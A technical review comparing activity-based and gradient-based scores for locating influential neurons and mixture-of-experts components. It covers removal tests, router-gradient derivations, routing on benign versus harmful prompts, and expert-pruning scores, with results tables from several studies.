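Activation did slightly worse than the shuffled groups, but this doesn't show that it is worse than chance. The shuffled groups contain only neurons from groups found by activation times gradient that had each explained at least one prompt. Many of these neurons are influential individually, so a random collection of them sometimes passes the tests. A fairer measure of chance would use neurons drawn from the whole model.

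The activity scores all measured how large a neuron's activation was at the last token of the prompt, not how often the neuron was active. A contrast in frequency would look for neurons that are active more often after "an" than elsewhere, and these may not be the five with the largest activations on a prompt ending in "an". The standardised score comes closest to such a contrast because it measures how unusual an activation is for that neuron. It explained the fewest prompts, which suggests that the poor result for activity isn't just due to neurons that are always highly active. However, it compares one prompt with text in general, while a contrast in frequency would average over many prompts of the same kind.

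The tests also favour gradients. They measure changes in the model's next prediction, and the best score uses the gradient of the log probability of that prediction. This is the right test if the aim is to find neurons that determine the next token, but it misses neurons with other effects. For example, a neuron might encode that a noun is plural and influence only a verb several tokens later. The tests would miss this effect because neurons are scored and removed only at the last token of each prompt.

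Another feature of the tests may explain the fairly good result for the gradient alone. A bare gradient can select neurons with no activation, like component C in the earlier example. Including an inactive neuron in a group does no harm, because removing it wouldn't change the prediction, but a group that lacks an important neuron can fail. Omissions therefore affect the results more than useless additions, which only take up places within the limit of 128 neurons. The ranking might be different if groups were limited to a few neurons.

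The comparison covers only the neurons of one model. Learned features are designed to be inactive most of the time and to respond to narrower properties of the text than neurons do, so their activity could be a better or worse guide to their influence.

### Factual answers

The same pattern appears when researchers remove a few neurons to see whether a model loses a fact. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) used questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. For each question, they chose ten feed-forward neurons by one of eight scores, set those neurons' weights to zero, and measured the probability of the correct answer. The activity scores again used magnitude, and none of the eight used a gradient.

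A neuron's output weights point towards some words in the model's vocabulary and away from others, and several of the scores use this. These scores are high when the correct answer ranks near the top of the words the neuron promotes. The table shows the probability of the correct answer after neurons are removed.

| Score used to choose the ten neurons | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
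| Activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| Activation times size of the output weights | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Rank of the answer among promoted words | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Activation times the rank measure | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Increase in the answer's log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |

Removing the ten most active neurons made the correct answer slightly more likely on average. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that many of these neurons promote competing words. In Llama-7B, however, the average log probability of the correct answer fell slightly, from −2.24 to −2.35.

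Activation was useful, however, when combined with the rank measure. In Llama-7B, removing neurons selected by the rank measure alone lowered the answer's probability from 21.5 to 18.1 per cent, while removing those selected by the rank measure multiplied by activation lowered it to 13.0 per cent. The rank measure partly substitutes for the gradient here, because it reflects whether the neuron's output favours the answer.

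The best-performing score was Yu and Ananiadou's own. It adds the neuron's output to the token's list of numbers, converts the result directly into next-token probabilities, skipping the later layers, and measures how much the answer's log probability increases. This approximates the part of the gate sensitivity that reaches the output without passing through later layers. The score needs no backward pass, but it misses neurons that work by activating other neurons. Nearly all the neurons it chose in Llama-7B were in the second half of the model, and Yu and Ananiadou use a separate score to find the neurons that activate those.

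### Memorised text

In removal tests, nobody knows for certain which neurons the model uses. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, addressed this problem by storing information in known neurons. They used 156 sentences defining terms that were new in 2021, such as a coronavirus variant, and models trained on older text. For each sentence, they picked neurons at random and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorised the sentence. They then checked how many of these neurons each score identified.

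A second test used passages that the models had memorised during their original training. It removed the highest-scoring neurons in every layer except the lowest and measured how many tokens of the passage the model still predicted correctly. A good score should identify neurons whose removal erases that passage but leaves other memorised passages intact.

Their activity score, again a magnitude, was the neuron's absolute activation multiplied by the size of its output weights, averaged over the tokens of the passage. They compared it with integrated gradients and Hard Concrete, a pruning method that puts a gate on each neuron and trains the gates so that as many as possible close while the model still reproduces the passage.

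The table's columns for planted neurons show the share of them each method found when the researchers planted a sentence in 0.1 per cent of the neurons and each method selected 0.1 per cent. The columns for lost accuracy show the drop, in percentage points, after removing 0.5 per cent of neurons from a model that had memorised the passage almost perfectly.

| Model | Planted neurons found, activation | Planted neurons found, integrated gradients | Planted neurons found, trained gates | Accuracy lost, activation | Accuracy lost, integrated gradients | Accuracy lost, trained gates |
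|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 7.5% | 13.8% | 47.5% | 29.5 | 40.8 | 57.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 21.6% | 18.0% | 48.5% | 25.5 | 30.3 | 53.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 34.0% | 29.3% | 46.4% | 26.8 | 32.3 | 57.7 |

Random selection would find 0.1 per cent of the planted neurons, so every method gives some information about where the text is. Integrated gradients erased memorised passages better than activation did and damaged other passages less. In Pythia 6.9B, removing the neurons chosen by integrated gradients lowered accuracy on other passages by 4.9 points, compared with 8.1 for the neurons chosen by activation.

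The activation score did better at finding planted neurons in both Pythia models, an exception to the general pattern. The way Chang and colleagues planted the sentences may have helped it. An output weight's gradient is proportional to the neuron's activation, so training changes the weights of very active neurons most and those of inactive neurons not at all. Training may also have enlarged these weights, and the activation score includes their size. But when the researchers planted each sentence in 1 per cent of the neurons and selected the same number, integrated gradients found more of the planted neurons in all four models they tested, including both Pythia models.

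The trained gates did much better than either score in most of these tests. They also use gradients, but they adjust all the gates together over many steps, so they can take account of how neurons combine. However, they did more damage to other passages, with a loss of 14.7 points in Pythia 6.9B. Chang and colleagues point out that this may not be an error, because a model could use the same neurons to memorise several related passages.

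### Removing half of the neurons at once

Activity has a clearer advantage when researchers remove a large share of the model. In *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) wanted to save computation by skipping unimportant neurons and attention heads, chosen separately for each generated token. They ranked the components in each layer, kept a fixed share, and had the model answer 817 questions. They measured activity as the magnitude of a component's output on the current token, so this does not test frequency either. They took gradients of the log probability of the next token.

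The table shows the answers' BLEU scores when half of the components were kept. BLEU measures how much a text overlaps with reference answers.

| Model | All components | Magnitude | Gradient alone | Activation times gradient | Absolute activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26.5 | 13.6 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 10.1 |
| Phi-2 | 33.9 | 25.3 | 5.3 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.7 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
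| MobiLlama 0.5B | 5.5 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

Magnitude did better than the signed activation-times-gradient score in all four models, but with 90 per cent of the components kept, the signed score did better in three of the four. In Llama-3-8B, the result was 20.7 for the signed score and 15.0 for magnitude.

The number of components removed can explain this reversal, because gradient scores become less reliable as more components are removed. Removing components by signed score has another weakness, because it takes out those with the most negative effects first. Suppose four neurons change the target by 5, −5, 0.1 and −0.1, for a total of zero. Removing the two neurons with the lowest signed scores leaves 5 and 0.1, which raises the total to 5.1. Removing the two with the smallest absolute effects keeps the total at zero. This helps explain why taking absolute values improved the results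 at 50 per cent in every model.

Magnitude still did better than the absolute score in all four models, perhaps because it doesn't depend on a single next token. A neuron that has no effect on the next token can still carry information that the model needs later in its answer. The task also differs from localisation, because keeping a model working requires most of the information in each layer, not only the part that explains one prediction.

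Song and colleagues got the best results in Llama-3-8B by adding a correction to the signed score, which raised BLEU to 24.5 with half of the components. They derived it from an upper bound on the error that arises when removing components in one layer changes the scores in later layers:

corrected score = a × g + ½ × |a| × G

Here a is the neuron's activation, g is its gradient, and G is the square root of the sum of the squared gradients of all neurons in the layer. Since G is the same for every neuron in a layer, the correction is proportional to activation magnitude.

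The correction should dominate the score. The squared gradients in a layer add up to G², so at most 100 neurons can have a gradient larger than a tenth of G. For every other neuron, the corrected score lies between 0.4 and 0.6 times |a| × G. A layer of Llama-3-8B has about 14,000 feed-forward neurons, so their ranking by this formula should be close to a ranking by magnitude. The large difference in BLEU between the corrected score (24.5) and magnitude (13.6) is therefore surprising. It could come from the few neurons with very large gradients, from the attention heads, or from a mismatch between the published formula and the code.

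## Routing counts and router gradients in mixture-of-experts models

Researchers don't need to choose a threshold to count how often a mixture-of-experts model uses each expert. They can also use a backward pass to measure how strongly the loss responds to the router's weights. Two studies from 2026 compared these counts and gradients on the same prompts. Both studies counted how often the model used each component, whereas most of the neuron experiments measured activation magnitude.

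### Two scores for an expert

The router has one row of weights for each expert. It takes the dot product of a token's vector with each row to get a raw score for that expert, called a logit, and sends the token to the k experts with the highest logits. Mixtral 8x7B, the model in the first study, has 32 layers with eight experts each, and k is 2.

*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) scores experts by count, as Wang and colleagues did. It divides the share of tokens that the router sends to an expert by k, the number of experts used per token, so the scores in each layer add up to one. Mixtral uses two of its eight experts per token, so an expert used on every token scores 0.5, and each expert would score 0.125 if the router used all eight equally.

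The router-gradient score is the average absolute derivative of the loss L with respect to the weights in the expert's row:

G = (|∂L/∂w(1)| + |∂L/∂w(2)| + … + |∂L/∂w(d)|) / d

Here d is the number of weights in the row, which is 4,096 in Mixtral. The second study, *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026), uses the same two scores and specifies the loss, which is the negative log probability of each prompt token given the tokens before it, averaged over the prompt.

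### Deriving the router gradient

Let h(t) be the numbers that reach the router for token t, and z(t) the expert's logit for that token. If one weight in the expert's row rises slightly, z(t) rises by that amount times the matching number in h(t), and this happens on every token. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂w = r(1)h(1) + r(2)h(2) + … + r(T)h(T)

where r(t) is the derivative of the loss with respect to z(t), and T is the number of tokens. The formula has the same form as the weight gradient for a neuron, an input multiplied by a response.

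The response depends on how the router turns logits into weights for the experts' outputs. Most routers use a softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. In Mixtral the sum covers only the selected experts, so their weights add up to one. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, a paper on reinforcement learning for MoE models, derive the logit gradient for this design. For a selected expert on one token, it is

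r = p × (s − S)

Here p is the expert's weight, and s is how fast the loss changes as the layer adds more of that expert's output. S is the weighted average of s over the selected experts.

The router gradient therefore measures how much the loss would change if the router shifted weight from the other selected experts to this one. The derivative for a gate on the expert's output is instead p × s, which estimates the effect of removing that output. If the router selects only two experts and they have the same s, both logit gradients are zero, no matter how much removing the experts' outputs would raise the loss.

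When the router selects two experts per token, as in Mixtral, any weight one expert gains the other loses, so their logit gradients are always equal and opposite. The router gradient for a single token therefore cannot show which expert matters more. Experts' scores can differ only because the router pairs them differently on different tokens.

### Experts the router did not select

If the softmax covers only the experts selected for a token, the logits of the other experts have zero gradient for that token. An expert with a count of zero therefore has a router-gradient score of zero. More generally, an expert's count is the number of tokens that can contribute to its gradient, so the two scores are not independent.

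Other models apply the softmax to all the experts and then keep the top k weights as they are. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) reports that OLMoE does this, while Qwen3 rescales the top k weights to add up to one. Rescaling gives the same weights as a softmax over the selected experts alone, as *Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* (2025) proves. Without rescaling, raising an unselected expert's logit lowers the selected experts' weights, so the gradient for that logit can be nonzero. The formula still holds if s is set to zero for unselected experts and S is the sum of p × s over the selected ones.

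The table shows an example for one token in a layer where the router selects two of four experts. The values of s are invented and are the same for both designs.

| Expert | s | Weight, softmax over selected experts | Gate derivative, p × s | Logit gradient | Weight, softmax over all experts | Logit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, selected | −1.0 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.12 | 0.45 | −0.18 |
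| 2, selected | −0.5 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 3, not selected | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 4, not selected | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

In the first design, S, the gate-weighted average of the gate derivatives, is 0.60 × −1.0 + 0.40 × −0.5 = −0.80, so the logit gradient for expert 1 is 0.60 × (−1.0 + 0.80) = −0.12. The gate multiplied by its derivative is three times as large for expert 1 as for expert 2, but their logit gradients are the same size. In the second design, S is −0.60, and the logit gradient for expert 3, which the router did not select, is three times as large as the gradient for expert 2, which it did select.

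The model never ran expert 3 on this token, so expert 3's gradient depends only on its probability of 0.15 and the usefulness of the two experts that did run, not on what expert 3 computes. In a model like OLMoE, part of an expert's router-gradient score can therefore come from tokens the expert never processed.

*Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024) points out that when the router selects one expert per token, a softmax over that expert alone always equals one and so has no gradient. Every expert in such a layer would have a router-gradient score of zero. Designers of these models avoid this by applying the softmax to all the experts before selecting one.

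In both designs, the derivative is taken with the set of selected experts held fixed. It measures the effect of small shifts in weight among those experts, but not the effect of routing the token to a different one.

### Cancellation between tokens

Taking the absolute value prevents cancellation, as Siddiky and colleagues say, but only between the weights in a row and between prompts. Opposite effects on different tokens of the same prompt can still cancel, as they can for a gate on an attention head. This lowers an expert's gradient score but doesn't change its routing count.

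Prompt length affects gradient scores for the same reason. The loss is averaged over tokens, so if the tokens' gradients point in unrelated directions, their average shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the prompt's length. A group of longer prompts may therefore have lower gradient scores only because of its length. The count score can also depend on length, as the second study's figures will show.

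### Gradients in different layers

Count scores add up to one in every layer, which puts the layers on the same scale, but neither study rescales gradients in this way. Raw gradients can differ between layers for reasons unrelated to importance. For example, multiplying the inputs to one layer's router and experts by ten, and dividing all the weights applied to them by ten, leaves every logit and expert output unchanged, so the model gives identical answers. But the router gradient contains h(t), so every router-gradient score in that layer becomes ten times as large.

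Trained models do have layers with different scales. Kim, Soro and Hwang (2026), in *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, measured the combined output of the experts in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The variance was 0.0012 in layer 12, 0.0022 in layer 24 and 0.0063 in layer 36, so the typical size of the output more than doubled from layer 12 to layer 36. Larger outputs make s larger if everything else is equal, but the loss may respond less to a change of a given size in later layers, where the numbers representing the token are also larger.

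All experts in a layer read the same inputs, so rescaling those inputs cannot change the order of the experts. This makes comparisons within a layer safer than a single ranking of the whole model. Janati, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) rank experts within each layer in *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They briefly trained Mixtral and recorded how much the length of each expert's row of router weights changed. For some experts, the change was about ten times what was typical for their layer. These experts were scattered through the model, with no concentration in any band of layers.

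This measure is related to the router gradient, because training uses gradients to update the weights. But Janati and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its size. Large gradients in one layer therefore don't produce correspondingly large changes there, which may be why their scores show no trend with depth.

### Counts and gradients in Mixtral

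Siddiky computed both scores on 10 benign and 10 harmful prompts and ranked all 256 of Mixtral's experts together. A score is more concentrated if fewer experts are needed to cover 80 per cent of its total.

| Measure | Counts, benign | Counts, harmful | Gradients, benign | Gradients, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts covering 80% of the score, mean over prompts | 151.1 | 154.3 | 52.0 | 57.9 |
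| Experts covering 80% of the score, prompts averaged first | 176 | 174 | 94 | 92 |
| Smallest effective number of experts in any layer | 6.19 | 6.03 | 2.89 | 3.22 |
| Experts in the top 10 for both groups | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

Much of the large gap in the first row could come from how the scores are scaled. Each of the 32 layers contributes exactly one to the total count, and no expert can score more than 0.5. Even if every layer sent all its tokens to just two of its experts, it would take 52 experts to cover 80 per cent of the total. The gradient score has no such limit across layers, so a few layers with large gradients can supply most of the total. The gradient average for benign prompts, 52.0 experts, happens to equal the minimum possible for counts.

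The third row avoids this problem because its values are calculated separately for each layer. The effective number of experts is e raised to the power of the entropy, which gives 8 if all eight experts have equal scores and 2 if two experts share the whole score equally. Calculated from counts, it averaged 6.7 across layers for benign prompts and 6.9 for harmful ones. Calculated from gradients, it was between about 4.5 and 5.9 in most layers and fell to around 3 in the last. Gradients are therefore more concentrated than counts within layers as well.

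A low effective number of experts under the gradient score could mean that a few experts matter on many tokens or that a few tokens matter a great deal. Every token adds the same amount to the routing counts, but the gradient gives more weight to tokens on which the loss is sensitive to routing. If one token dominated the gradient, the two experts it was routed to would share nearly the whole score, and the effective number would be close to 2. This is the minimum, because the gradients of a layer's router rows sum to zero, so no expert can hold more than half of the score.

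Counts and gradients also peak at different depths. Siddiky took the highest score any expert had in each layer for each prompt, then averaged these over the prompts. For counts, this average was highest in layers 8 to 15, reaching 0.298 for benign prompts (in layer 15) and 0.303 for harmful ones (in layer 8), only slightly above the average of about 0.24 over all layers. For gradients, it rose about 93-fold on benign prompts, from 0.00005 in the first layer to 0.0048 in the last, and about 120-fold on harmful ones.

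Siddiky interprets the steep rise as showing where routing matters most for the loss. This is plausible, because the last layer's output goes almost directly into the prediction, with no later layers to compensate for a change. But differences in scale between layers could also produce a rise, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations. The peak in the counts shows where the router uses its experts most unevenly. This doesn't measure importance, because a layer could use its experts equally even if every choice mattered.

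The overlap between the two groups' lists of top experts also needs careful interpretation, because depth alone would produce some of it. The eight experts that both groups share in their top ten by gradient are all in the last four layers. If each group's ten were drawn at random from those layers, the lists would share about three experts on average. The eight shared experts include exactly two from each of the four layers, which fits the result that each token gives its two experts equal and opposite logit gradients.

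Eight shared experts is still many more than three, which suggests that routing affects the prediction of both kinds of prompt through mostly the same experts, perhaps because both contain ordinary English. The high overlap is another reason to use a contrast score.

The groups shared only three of their top 10 experts by routing count, but this is weak evidence that they use different experts. In Siddiky's data, the highest mean score for any expert over the benign prompts was 0.276 and the top five averaged 0.245, so counts are similar across many experts. With only 10 prompts per group, small random differences can change the top 10. Comparing two random halves of the benign prompts would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

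Siddiky also sorted the experts into those shared by the two groups and those that favour one of them. He classed 216 as shared by count and 245 by gradient, using thresholds he chose by inspecting each set of scores. To count as favouring a group by gradient, an expert's scores for the two groups had to differ by at least 0.0001. No expert in the first layer had an average gradient score above about 0.00005, so none there could have met this threshold.

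In a test of whether the selected experts affected the model's refusals, neither ranking was uniformly better.

### Routing in five models

Siddiky and colleagues repeated the analysis in five models, using 500 benign and 500 malicious prompts in each. For both counts and gradients, they scored each expert by its average on malicious prompts minus its average on benign ones. Both rankings therefore use contrast scores, so comparing them is fairer than comparing a raw count with a gradient.

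The table gives their routing statistics, which are based on counts. The effective share is the effective number of experts in a layer divided by the number available, averaged over prompts and layers.

| Model | Experts per layer | Experts per token | Experts in total | Effective share, benign | Effective share, malicious | Shared top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 256 | 90% | 89% | 4 |
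| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 4 | 1,440 | 75% | 75% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 64 | 6 | 1,728 | 61% | 59% | 6 |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 1,024 | 64% | 61% | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6,144 | 35% | 34% | 7 |

The two groups of prompts had very similar routing patterns. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), was between 0.007 and 0.041. In Mixtral, the groups shared four of their top 10 experts by count, close to the three in the smaller study, so the low overlap is probably not just a result of chance from using 10 prompts. Mixtral also uses its experts more evenly than the other four models, which makes its top 10 less distinct.

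Routing was slightly more concentrated for malicious prompts than for benign ones in all five models. The share of experts that accounted for 90 per cent of the routing counts was smaller by 2 percentage points in Mixtral and 7 in OLMoE. But the direction of such small differences isn't consistent. The effective number of experts in Mixtral's layers 8 to 15 was slightly lower for malicious prompts than for benign ones (6.91 against 7.00), whereas in the smaller study, averaged over all layers, it was higher for harmful prompts.

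Prompt length could also affect these figures. If Qwen3 chose its 8 experts from 128 at random, about 14 per cent of the experts in a layer would receive no tokens from a 30-token prompt, while almost none would be left out in Mixtral. Part of the difference in effective share between the models therefore comes from the number of experts, and a group of shorter prompts would look more concentrated even if the model routed tokens in the same way. The benign prompts came from AEGIS2.0 and the malicious ones from AdvBench, so a contrast between the two groups could reflect differences in length, style or topic as well as harmfulness.

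In tests on separate prompts, gradient-ranked experts mattered more to refusals than count-ranked ones in 24 of 25 comparisons under each of two budgets.

The result is surprising because the gradient comes from a loss on the prompt, not the response. The score therefore reflects how routing affects the prediction of the user's words and the chat format around them. Siddiky and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a refusal objective. The last prompt token contributes nothing to the score in any layer, because it affects only the prediction of the response's first word, which the loss excludes. The contrast between groups may partly make up for this if the experts that matter for reading a malicious request also matter for answering it.

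Both studies come from one group at the University of Hawaii, so the router-gradient score still needs an independent test. *Beyond Routing* (2026), by a different group, supports part of the score. For each token, the researchers measured how much the loss improved when they shifted a layer's weight onto one of the eight selected experts. The router's scores barely predicted which expert would help most, with an average rank correlation of 0.03, while a gradient estimate reached 0.60. Apart from its sign, this estimate has the same form as s − S in the formula for the logit gradient. However, the experiment compared experts on one token at a time and tested the gradient against router scores instead of routing counts.

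## When routing frequency helps to choose which experts to keep

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few experts for each token, but the computer has to hold all of them in memory. *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts account for 116 billion of the 122 billion parameters in Qwen3.5-122B. To save memory, engineers delete whole experts, which is called expert pruning. Their results show how well routing frequency identifies the experts worth keeping. Most of the scores compared with routing frequency also need only forward passes, so these results test frequency counts more than gradient scores. None of the comparisons below includes the router-gradient score.

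The usual procedure is to run the model on a sample of text (the calibration text), score the experts in each layer, delete the lowest-scoring ones, and test the smaller model without retraining it.

### The damage from removing one expert

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, start from what happens to one token when one expert disappears. A layer's output is the sum of g(i) × f(i) over the selected experts. Here f(i) is the output of expert i, and g(i) is its gate weight, the weight that the router gives to that output. (This is part of the model, unlike the gates that researchers place on components.)

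If expert j is removed, the router selects the expert with the next-highest logit, r, and rescales the weights to new values g′. The layer's output changes by

g(j)f(j) + ρ

The first term is the lost contribution. The second, ρ, is the effect of rerouting. It equals the sum of (g(i) − g′(i))f(i) over the other selected experts, minus the replacement expert's contribution, g′(r)f(r). The damage from removing expert j is the length of the total change, summed over all tokens the router had sent to j.

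An exact calculation would require rerouting the tokens separately for each expert. Liu and colleagues avoid this by ignoring ρ, which leaves

D(j) = sum of g(j) × ‖f(j)‖ over the tokens routed to j

where ‖f(j)‖ is the length of the expert's output, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They checked the shortcut on half a million tokens of web text in four models. The exact and approximate rankings mostly agreed on about 95 per cent or more of the experts to delete, and on at least 85 per cent in the worst case.

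D(j) equals the number of tokens routed to the expert times its average contribution per token, just as expected influence equals activation frequency times conditional influence. But D(j) measures only the change in one layer's output. A gradient of the loss would also reflect whether later layers respond to that change.

### A family of scores

Liu and colleagues turn the three ingredients of D(j) into a family of scores:

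S(b, α, β) = (1 / N^b) × sum of g^α × ‖f‖^β over the tokens routed to the expert

N is the number of those tokens. If b is 0, the score is a total, so experts that the router uses more often tend to score higher. If b is 1, the score is an average per routed token, so frequency no longer affects it directly. The exponents α and β, each 0, 1 or 2, set how strongly the gate weight and the output's length affect the score.

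Most scores in the literature belong to this family. The table applies six of them to two invented experts in a run of 1,000 tokens. The router sends 400 tokens to the first expert, with a gate weight of 0.2 and an output of length 1. It sends 20 tokens to the second, with a gate weight of 0.3 and an output of length 10.

| Score | (b, α, β) | What it measures | Frequent, weak expert | Rare, strong expert |
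|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | (0, 0, 0) | Number of tokens | 400 | 20 |
| SEER | (0, 1, 0) | Total gate weight | 80 | 6 |
| Expert activation norm (EAN) | (0, 0, 1) | Total output length | 400 | 200 |
| Routed contribution norm (RCN) | (0, 1, 1) | Total contribution, D(j) | 80 | 60 |
| REAP | (1, 1, 1) | Average contribution | 0.2 | 3 |
| Mean activation norm (MAN) | (1, 0, 1) | Average output length | 1 | 10 |

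All four totals rank the frequent expert above the rare one, while both averages reverse this order. The totals give the correct order for this calibration text, because removing the frequent expert does more damage (80 versus 60).

Now suppose the model will have to write code, and the router sends 200 of 1,000 code tokens to the strong expert and 100 to the weak one. If the gate weights and output lengths stay the same, the damage is 600 for the strong expert and 20 for the weak one. The averages from the first text already ranked the experts in this order, because they don't depend on how often the router chose each expert. But an expert that received a single token and produced an output of length 50 would get the highest MAN score, although removing it would hardly matter on either text.

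### Keeping every ability

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on four models and 16 benchmarks covering code, writing, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They calibrated on C4, a collection of English web pages, and removed a quarter of the experts from every layer. The table gives averages as percentages. MSAN is the same as MAN but uses squared lengths.

| Model | Unpruned | Frequency | Strongest earlier score | Better of MAN and MSAN |
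|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 39.6 | 12.4 | 17.3 (REAP) | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 44.3 | 15.5 | 20.9 (EAN) | 23.7 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 65.4 | 38.0 | 45.6 (REAP) | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 72.4 | 41.1 | 61.9 (REAP) | 70.7 |

The reported average gain of 4.0 points is the average difference between the last two columns. It uses whichever of the two new scores did better in each model, and more than half of it comes from Qwen3. The same choice of scores gives an average gain of 13.6 points over frequency alone.

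EAN and MAN differ only in b, so comparing them shows the effect of frequency. Dropping frequency raised the average by 3.4 points in OLMoE, 7.0 in ERNIE and 29.6 in Qwen3, but lowered it by about 2 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Pruning Qwen3 by frequency removed experts that it needed for coding. Its score on EvalPlus, a group of coding tests, fell from 87.1 per cent to zero, compared with 86.8 after pruning with MAN. The model still scored 90.4 per cent on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematical word problems, down from 92.3. Its writing and multiple-choice scores barely changed and were higher than with MAN.

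Web pages contain little code, so the router rarely selected the experts needed for code, and they were marked for deletion because of their low counts. This is bad for someone who wants a good general model but encouraging for localisation. It suggests that experts the router seldom uses on ordinary text can be essential to a particular ability, and comparing how often it uses each expert on code and on web text might identify them.

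### Keeping one task

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with calibration text that matched the task, using programming exercises for the coding benchmarks and mathematical problems for the mathematics benchmarks. The next table averages two benchmarks of each kind, again with a quarter of the experts removed. They evaluated a single pruned model on all four benchmarks when calibrating with web text, but used a separate pruned model for each task when calibrating with matched text.

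| Model | Unpruned | Frequency, web text | MAN, web text | Frequency, matched text | MAN, matched text | Best score, matched text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 32.0 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 29.6 | 25.4 | 30.6 (RCN) |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 39.0 | 0.9 | 8.0 | 26.5 | 31.7 | 33.9 (REAP) |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 68.1 | 31.8 | 45.0 | 64.2 | 66.3 | 67.2 (RCE) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.1 | 27.5 | 73.6 | 72.8 | 74.0 | 74.2 (EAN) |

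(RCE is RCN with both factors squared.) In the first three models, changing the text made far more difference than changing the score. In Qwen3, starting from frequency on web text, switching to MAN helped as much as switching to matched text. MAN performed almost the same with either text. On matched text, frequency came within 3 points of the best score in OLMoE and Qwen3 and within 4 in ERNIE, though it never had the best average rank.

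Liu and colleagues conclude that pruning for one task can benefit from keeping frequency and gate weights in the score, but the evidence for keeping frequency is mixed. RCN and REAP differ only in b, as do EAN and MAN, so each pair again isolates frequency. In both pairs, the version with frequency had a better average rank across the four benchmarks in OLMoE and Qwen3, and a worse one in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and ERNIE. Where the researchers tested two pruning levels, this result held at both. Unlike OLMoE and Qwen3, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and ERNIE have shared experts that process every token. These might take over some of the common work that makes an expert's frequency informative, but with only four models the pattern could be a coincidence.

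### Rarely used experts and "super experts"

He, Ding and colleagues (2026) also directly tested the claim that rarely used experts contribute little. In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, they removed the less active experts from GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Performance fell by more than 10 per cent even when they kept the most active 75 per cent. They conclude that the "long-tailed" experts, which the router seldom chooses, hold knowledge that the model needs.

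They contrast this with a 2025 paper by Su and colleagues on "super experts", which they describe as a few experts that dominate the routing and whose removal sharply degrades the model. Both findings can be true, because frequent experts can matter a great deal even if the rest aren't expendable. The result from He and colleagues also doesn't show that frequency is a poor guide, since deleting a different quarter of the experts might have degraded the model even more.

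*Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of removing half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts: keeping the most frequently used half and keeping a random half. Keeping the most frequently used experts gave worse results on general tests but far better results on mathematics. On general tests, with C4 as the calibration data, the model averaged 29.4 per cent with the most frequently used experts and 48.2 per cent with a random half. On mathematics, with mathematical problems as the calibration data, it averaged 53.0 per cent with the most frequently used experts and 10.9 per cent with a random half.

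Redundancy may be one reason for the poor general result. In *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) found that frequency-based scores tend to select experts that duplicate one another. They kept a few experts per layer, joined them into one ordinary feed-forward block, and briefly trained the result to imitate the original model. The best of their seven scores, which gave higher values to sets of experts with different outputs, led to average accuracy 5.7 percentage points higher than the worst. Their method is a more extreme test than ordinary pruning, because it can leave as few as 8 of 128 experts and no router to choose among them.

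### Frequency as a weight

Wang and colleagues found a use for frequency that avoids the duplication. They average each expert's output over the calibration text and choose a set of experts whose averages can reproduce those of the whole layer. In their method PEEP, the error of a set is

sum over all experts i of w(i) × ‖m(i) − m̂(i)‖²

where m(i) is expert i's average output and m̂(i) is the closest approximation to it that can be made by combining the averages of the kept experts. The method builds the set one expert at a time, adding whichever expert explains the most of what is left. An expert that duplicates one already in the set adds almost nothing, however often the router uses it. A second method, DCEP, instead matches each expert to the most similar one in the set, comparing both the average and the spread of their outputs.

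The weight w(i) determines which experts the set must reproduce well. The table shows Qwen3-30B-A3B's average scores on general and mathematical tests for different choices of w(i).

| Weight w(i) | PEEP, quarter removed | DCEP, quarter removed | PEEP, half removed | DCEP, half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all experts | 70.0 | 70.0 | 46.1 | 51.0 |
| Routing frequency | 75.0 | 74.0 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
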